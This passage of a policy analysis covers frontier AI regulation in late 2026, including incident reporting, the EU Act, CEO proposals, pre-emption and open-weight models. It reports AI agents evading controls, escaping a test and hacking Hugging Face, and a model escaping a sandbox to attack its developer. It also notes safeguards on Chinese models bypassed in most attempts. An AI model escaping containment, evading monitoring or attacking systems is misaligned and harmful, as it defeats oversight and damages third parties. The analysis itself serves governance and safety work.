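Under the state laws, officials should also receive reports of accidents. In California these go to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028. Nobody outside government can yet count the reports or judge whether they led to anything.

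The definition of an incident is so narrow that few events may qualify. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without hurting anyone, and probably did far less than $1 billion in damage.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident may qualify, because the agents evaded OpenAI's controls during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a lawyer could argue about almost every word of the definition. If the law is this unclear about the best-known AI incident of the year, it will miss many lesser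 ones. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring developers to report any theft of weights or escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was hurt.

The Code of Practice does better here because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model, even if no one is injured. OpenAI told the public one day after finding that its agents were connected to the attack, sooner than any of the three laws would have required. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in, so pressure from the victim explains OpenAI's quick disclosure at least as well as the law does.

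California's and New York's laws cover the part of development where the attack occurred. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight, and the company must send the state a summary of its assessments, normally every three months. An official who read those summaries closely might notice that monitors were missing, but neither law lets that official order the company to add them.

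### The Commission's first cases

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $900 million, enough to affect when it releases a model.

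By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, after each had disclosed that agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. No decision has followed, so it is too early to say whether the Act has made either company safer.

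The companies have at least one serious defence, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission's case would be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, than for the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The companies' reading would exempt the stage of development in which the worst known failures have happened, while the Commission's would require a company to manage a model's risks while still building it.

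The Act has also had limited effect so far because developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The laws have so far had a clearer effect on developers' documents than on their models. Large developers now have legal reasons to publish frameworks, describe their tests and prepare for reports. New York's legislators conceded in the amended act that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice, and said they wanted disclosures to become more consistent. There is still no public case of one of these laws making a company delay or cancel a model. Unreported cases could exist, since a company that drops a risky plan on its lawyers' advice has little reason to announce it.

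### What three chief executives proposed

By the summer of 2026, the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for more than disclosure. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans within five weeks of one another. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that all three wanted independent third parties to test frontier models before release. They also wanted one American-led body to set standards, certify companies and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

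They agreed less about how much power the government should have. The industry-funded body in Google's self-certification plan would be called the Federal AI Regulation Organization. Pielemeier and colleagues add that accounting-style firms would audit each company every year, at first mainly to check whether it had followed its own stated process. That would give SB 53's approach federal backing and add an auditor, but it would do little about a company whose process is weak.

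The federal testing centre in OpenAI's plan is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which already tests models. OpenAI doesn't say whether CAISI could halt a release, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement that Constantin describes. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's June proposal for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure danger or set thresholds. A regulator can't apply a threshold that nobody has defined, so in practice the override would take effect long before the safeguards did.

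In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency was the right policy in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. Amodei changed his mind because models such as Mythos Preview had, in his view, made the risks concrete. He now wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which keeps unsafe aircraft on the ground. Qualified outsiders would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government could block a model that failed.

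His essay of 30 November went further and set out five principles. The table draws on Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI* and adds the nearest existing rule for comparison.

| Principle | What the law would require | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess every frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | California and New York require summaries of risks from internal use |
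| Testing and auditing | A government agency or licensed testers examine models; the government can block a release or a training run | The European Commission can restrict a model, but does not approve it first |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company, as bank supervisors do | None; companies admit them voluntarily |
| Speed limit | A wait before a new model may help to improve its successors | None |
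| Pacing | Block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Company frameworks and the Code of Practice, with thresholds that developers largely set |

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. An agency would decide whether the safeguards matched the danger, which would address the weakness of laws that rely on the company's own policy. But the agency would have to make judgements that METR and Anthropic could not agree on, even with full access to the evidence. In September Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. He now prefers capability thresholds, because a company can proceed past one by making its model safer, while a cap slows careful and careless companies alike.

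### A wait of 60 to 90 days

The speed limit, the newest idea, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build a better one with less and less human involvement. Amodei recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic itself waits 14 days before doing so.

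If each new model makes research about 26% faster, as in the rough estimate used earlier, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set a company back 16 to 23 days' work per model, compared with less than four under Anthropic's version. Research would slow noticeably but not stop, because researchers would keep using the previous model. In return, evaluators would have two or three months to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it shapes its successors. The same wait would have a much larger effect if a model made research five times as fast, which is also when the wait would matter most.

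The Reuters report in The Straits Times interprets the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure on companies. That reading is reasonable and, if correct, illustrates the competition argument well, because a company that thinks 60 days is right adopts 14 when it must act alone. But Amodei also called his company's version an experiment and said that it might grow, so part of the gap may be ordinary caution about a new procedure.

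Enforcing a wait would be difficult. An inspector can see when a company releases a model, but not whether an engineer used it to fix a bug in the training code, so the rule would need evaluators inside the company. It would also need a clear definition of improving a model, including whether that covers safety research that also makes a model more capable. A company could try to avoid the rule by describing a new model as an update to an old one. These are reasons to define the rule carefully and to try it at several companies before setting the length of the wait in law.

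Hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. According to Parekh, they called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with the limits rising only as companies prove their safeguards work, but they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. If the competition argument is right, such limits would last only until one company thought it could gain by exceeding them.

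### The bill that Anthropic circulated

In his essays, Amodei asks for more than his company had been requesting in private. In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

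The dispute was mostly about the draft's narrow test for blocking a model. The test uses the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53, which requires developers to assess risks of that size. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if such a risk was also imminent. A regulator can seldom prove that a catastrophe is imminent before a model is on sale, so the government might almost never be able to use the power.

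Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He argued that the draft might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today, and could discourage Congress from passing a stronger law later. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft put the company's June proposals into legal language and did not include everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) includes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but thought that even a compromise offer should not have started so low. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

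The November essay is closer to what the critics wanted, and Parekh reads it as allowing the government to stop a training run even without an imminent risk. It also reverses the emphasis on state law. But writing an essay is easier than defending a bill in Congress, so the revised text will be better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

### Congress, the states and pre-emption

In December 2026 the United States still has no federal statute on frontier safety, so the most important question in Washington is how a federal law would affect state laws. Congress can override state law, which is called pre-emption. States may add to a federal law that sets a floor, but not to one that sets a ceiling. If Congress required companies to report incidents within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but would lose it under a ceiling.

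Supporters of a federal ceiling on state rules argue that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty different rules for one model, and that safety from cyberattacks and weapons is a national matter. These are good reasons for a ceiling once Congress has set an adequate standard, but poor reasons for cancelling state laws before writing one, as some in Congress tried to do in 2025. So far the burden on companies has also been lighter than supporters suggest, because New York copied California's definitions and most of its duties.

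The proposals differ in how they treat state law. Hyperdimensional's proposal would combine federal transparency rules with a three-year bar on certain state AI laws. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism". Pielemeier and colleagues describe it as letting similar state laws build towards a national standard, each with a safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. Representative Sam Liccardo's proposal would have CAISI identify the industry's best practices for each kind of risk, and would protect models that meet them from liability under state law.

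Liccardo expects competition to push developers towards safer models, so that CAISI can keep raising its standard. If the competition argument is right, the opposite will happen with risks that customers do not pay to avoid. If every company does little about such a risk, even the best practice will be poor, and a company could earn its protection with little effort. His plan would work better if CAISI could demand more than the best company already does.

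Amodei now favours a federal floor. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that states "should be free to go further in most areas". He also argues that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. These positions put him at odds with Liccardo's bargain and with President Trump, who has tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge state laws in court, but it cannot repeal them.

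The midterm elections of November 2026 made broad pre-emption less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. The bills now before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, lapse when the new Congress begins unless they pass first. A new bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate and then Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Trump still opposed federal legislation in September. Either side can therefore probably block the other, which leaves the states free to act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its 72-hour deadline will become the one that the largest American developers have to plan for.

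## Whether national rules work when foreign developers are outside them

Neither New York nor Congress can easily punish a developer in Beijing that has no staff or assets in the United States. Critics of national rules conclude that a country that restrains its own developers falls behind without becoming safer, because foreign developers will soon release similar models anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments could no longer keep malicious actors from getting powerful hacking abilities.

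The objection succeeds only if foreign developers will soon match whatever the rule holds back and will then publish it without comparable safeguards. If they took years to catch up, the rule would still provide that time to prepare. Even if they caught up quickly, the rule would keep working as long as they also withheld dangerous models.

Even if both claims are true, the objection applies only to harm that anyone with a similar model could cause. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, so a rule requiring live monitoring of such tests might have prevented the attack, whatever Chinese companies were publishing.

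### How far behind open-weight models are

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, compared models on an index of hacking ability. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best hosted models had six to seven months earlier. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index of general ability and found that, on 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind the first publicly available hosted model to reach the same score.

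Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the skill each measured. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a June 2026 model, at attacking three simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so Kimi was then about five months behind in hacking, but only 64 days behind on Raschka's general index. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data may explain part of the longer lag in hacking. Barry's estimate also predates the release of Kimi's weights.

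The choice of dates matters too. Raschka's 64 days had grown to 93 by 3 December because another 29 days had passed. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot had offered hosted access from 23 October, and counting from then would cut the 64 days to 52. The later date, when the weights were released, is the right one for judging misuse because nobody could remove Kimi's safeguards without the weights.

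Open-weight models also look better on tests whose questions are public, possibly because developers have trained on similar material. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Similarly, Z.AI ranked the coding ability of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written itself (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

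Most other estimates fall between Raschka's and Barry's. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months based on the length of tasks models can complete. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap in general ability has not narrowed in the same way, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at about three months for October 2025. The capability claim is therefore broadly right, although these figures exclude models that the leading companies have built but not released.

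### How much a country can slow down

Developers with a four-month lead can stay ahead under some rules but not others. If a law adds 60 days of testing before each release and developers keep working in the meantime, their lead falls to about two months and stays there. If a law slows research itself by a quarter, the lead shrinks by about a week every month and disappears after 16 months, provided foreign developers keep up their pace. Foreign developers might slow down too, because some of them allegedly train on the answers of American models, and a developer that learns by copying the leader slows down when the leader does.

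Amodei argues that delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment. All estimates of the US lead over foreign developers are shorter than that, so the United States could not delay that long alone and still keep its lead.

The objection has more force against limits on publishing weights. On 3 December, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best hosted models, about three months further back than Kimi. If Amazon had been forbidden to publish Ergo, a more capable Chinese model would still have been available. A limit would matter much more if an American company wanted to publish the weights of its best hosted model, because publication would give attackers several months of progress at once.

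### What a few months can buy

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of what defenders can do with a head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything similar. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and the flaws still had to be fixed after they were found. GLM-5.3 arrived less than five months after Mythos Preview but did not fully close the capability gap. Baptista and Chen (2026) report Z.AI's own results, in which GLM-5.3 slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but was much worse at turning them into working attacks (54.4% to 78.0%).

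How much a head start protects people depends on how quickly they install updates. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate for 90 days and need 30 days to fix each one. The table gives the share of these flaws that would be fixed on a user's system by the time an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

| System | Head start of 150 days | Head start of 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser updated every week | 100% | 63% |
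| Factory control system updated once a year | 21% | 5% |

Two extra months make a large difference to both, but most of the factory's flaws remain either way. Defenders also have limited time and staff. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a surge in newly disclosed vulnerabilities in October and reports of overstretched emergency teams. If defenders cannot fix flaws as fast as models find them, a longer head start mostly adds to the backlog of known, unfixed flaws.

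A past head start gives little protection against attacks that begin with a published fix. Open-source projects often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 try this on six versions of Firefox. It succeeded every time, within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computing per version, although the team had spent more than $100,000 on experiments and preparation. A similar effort against Google Chrome failed.

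Firefox ships updates every week, so if developers publish a fix just after one update, an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit from it has about five days to use that exploit before the next update. This can happen again with each new fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster, which would help whether or not anyone restricts AI models.

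A delay of a few months would probably help less against biological weapons, because governments need years to build up vaccine stocks and laboratory capacity. It could still be useful if a government had a specific measure ready, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders.

### What Chinese law requires

China's main AI rules, the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, cover both open-weight and hosted models. Özcan and colleagues found that they focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and less on the unexpected abilities of advanced models. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. China therefore has the beginnings of an approval system, and Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) argues that it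 could be used for dangerous models too. But the measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China, so they are poorly suited to cases where a foreigner downloads an open-weight model and runs it abroad.

Chinese authorities are adding to these rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new safety framework published in September extends oversight to AI agents and open-source models, although the penalties Mills mentions were for failing to label AI-made content. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led safety benchmark that covers problems such as data leaks and false answers. Officials are also preparing standards that cover AI from development to deployment and address loss of human control, but *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment*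 (AiSeek, 2026) gives no timetable for them.

Chinese courts could also put some pressure on developers. Under a recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This standard could eventually make companies more careful, but a foreign victim of a modified Chinese model would have great difficulty using it.

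None of these measures clearly stops a company from publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking. In July, analysts interviewed for *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) thought that regulation might soon change.

### What Chinese developers do

Company practice changed faster than the law in the second half of 2026.

| Developer | Step taken before or at release | Date |
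|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | Held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks of security checks | August |
| Moonshot AI | Cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro and offered hosted access for 12 days first | October–November |
| DeepSeek | Published a risk policy with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models | December |
| MiniMax | Left some abilities out of the public version of its M4 model | December |

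Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, Z.AI was the first Chinese developer to cite safety as grounds for delaying the release of a model's weights. The delay did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so it has a reason to emphasise these results, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. That model refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

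Z.AI also publishes little about safety. CAISI noted that the company had reported no safeguard results for GLM-5.2. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, acknowledges that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives scores on more than a dozen capability tests, but none for safeguards.

The December announcements are the companies' own accounts, reported by the state-run *Global Times*. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax found M4 could escape a sandbox and attack the company's own systems, which gave the company a self-interested reason to be cautious. MiniMax will offer the missing abilities to a few approved research institutions in China. This will make them harder for both attackers and defenders abroad to obtain.

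The claim about conduct was therefore close to the truth in early 2026, but it is now too sweeping. Several leading Chinese developers have shown that they will delay or weaken a release. Their restraint is voluntary, however, and a company under pressure from Moonshot or DeepSeek can abandon it as easily as an American company can.

### Safety as a condition of market access

MacCarthy proposes that the United States allow a model on the American market only if it meets US safety rules, and ban those that fail, whether they are open or hosted, foreign or domestic. Domestic and foreign companies would then face the same requirements in that market, and foreign developers would have a reason to comply. The government currently appears to leave open-weight models out of its review, which gives up that leverage over their developers.

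MacCarthy argues, against the usual objection that criminals would just download a banned model, that they would still need somewhere to get it and somewhere to run it, and that American law can reach Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The size of current models supports him. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which fill 753 gigabytes at one byte each, so running it takes at least six of Nvidia's H200 chips, equipment that few people own.

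This obstacle is temporary, however. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A well-funded group can also rent computers in another country, and MacCarthy accepts that companies and customers beyond the reach of American law are the real problem. A ban could make weights that people have already downloaded harder to find and run, but it could not remove them. Hugging Face counted 410,074 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

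A ban would also hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. This is a reason to ban only models that fail a demanding test and to let vetted security teams use even those. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The European Union's reach

The EU has made its rules a condition of market access. The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and under its preamble this includes offering the model as a direct download. The Commission's first planned investigations are of two foreign companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

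Those two companies have European customers to lose. Z.AI had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, so its maximum fine under the Act would be the fixed €15 million, roughly a sixth of that revenue. That would hurt if the Commission could collect it, but a developer with no European assets or paying customers could ignore the fine. An order to withdraw the model would keep law-abiding European businesses from using it, but would not affect copies on private computers or downloads elsewhere.

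California and New York are in a weaker position, because the main duties in their laws begin at $500 million in annual revenue. If Z.AI's revenue keeps doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it will not pass that figure until 2028.

### Agreements between governments

Amodei wants frontier AI companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards, with government support. He also wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while recognising that compliance is hard to verify. The companies' standards could stop American, French and Canadian developers from weakening safeguards to compete with one another, but would not cover the Chinese companies that publish the most capable open-weight models.

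MacCarthy thinks that the United States and China could cooperate on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, as their police already do against online scams and child abuse networks. The two countries' AI incident hotline of September 2026 fits that approach. A hotline can help one government warn the other about an escaped agent or a stolen model, and can make either less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. It does not restrict what developers train or publish, and it cannot recall model weights that have already been released.

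An agreement not to publish weights above a certain level of danger would do more than a limit on training and be easier to verify. Inspectors need access to data centres and internal records to tell how fast a company is developing models, but anyone can see when it publishes one, and institutes such as AISI and CAISI can test the weights within weeks. Nobody could undo a violation, so the agreement would have to require testing before publication. It would also have to include every country with a capable developer, because a single company outside it could publish weights as dangerous as those the others had withheld.
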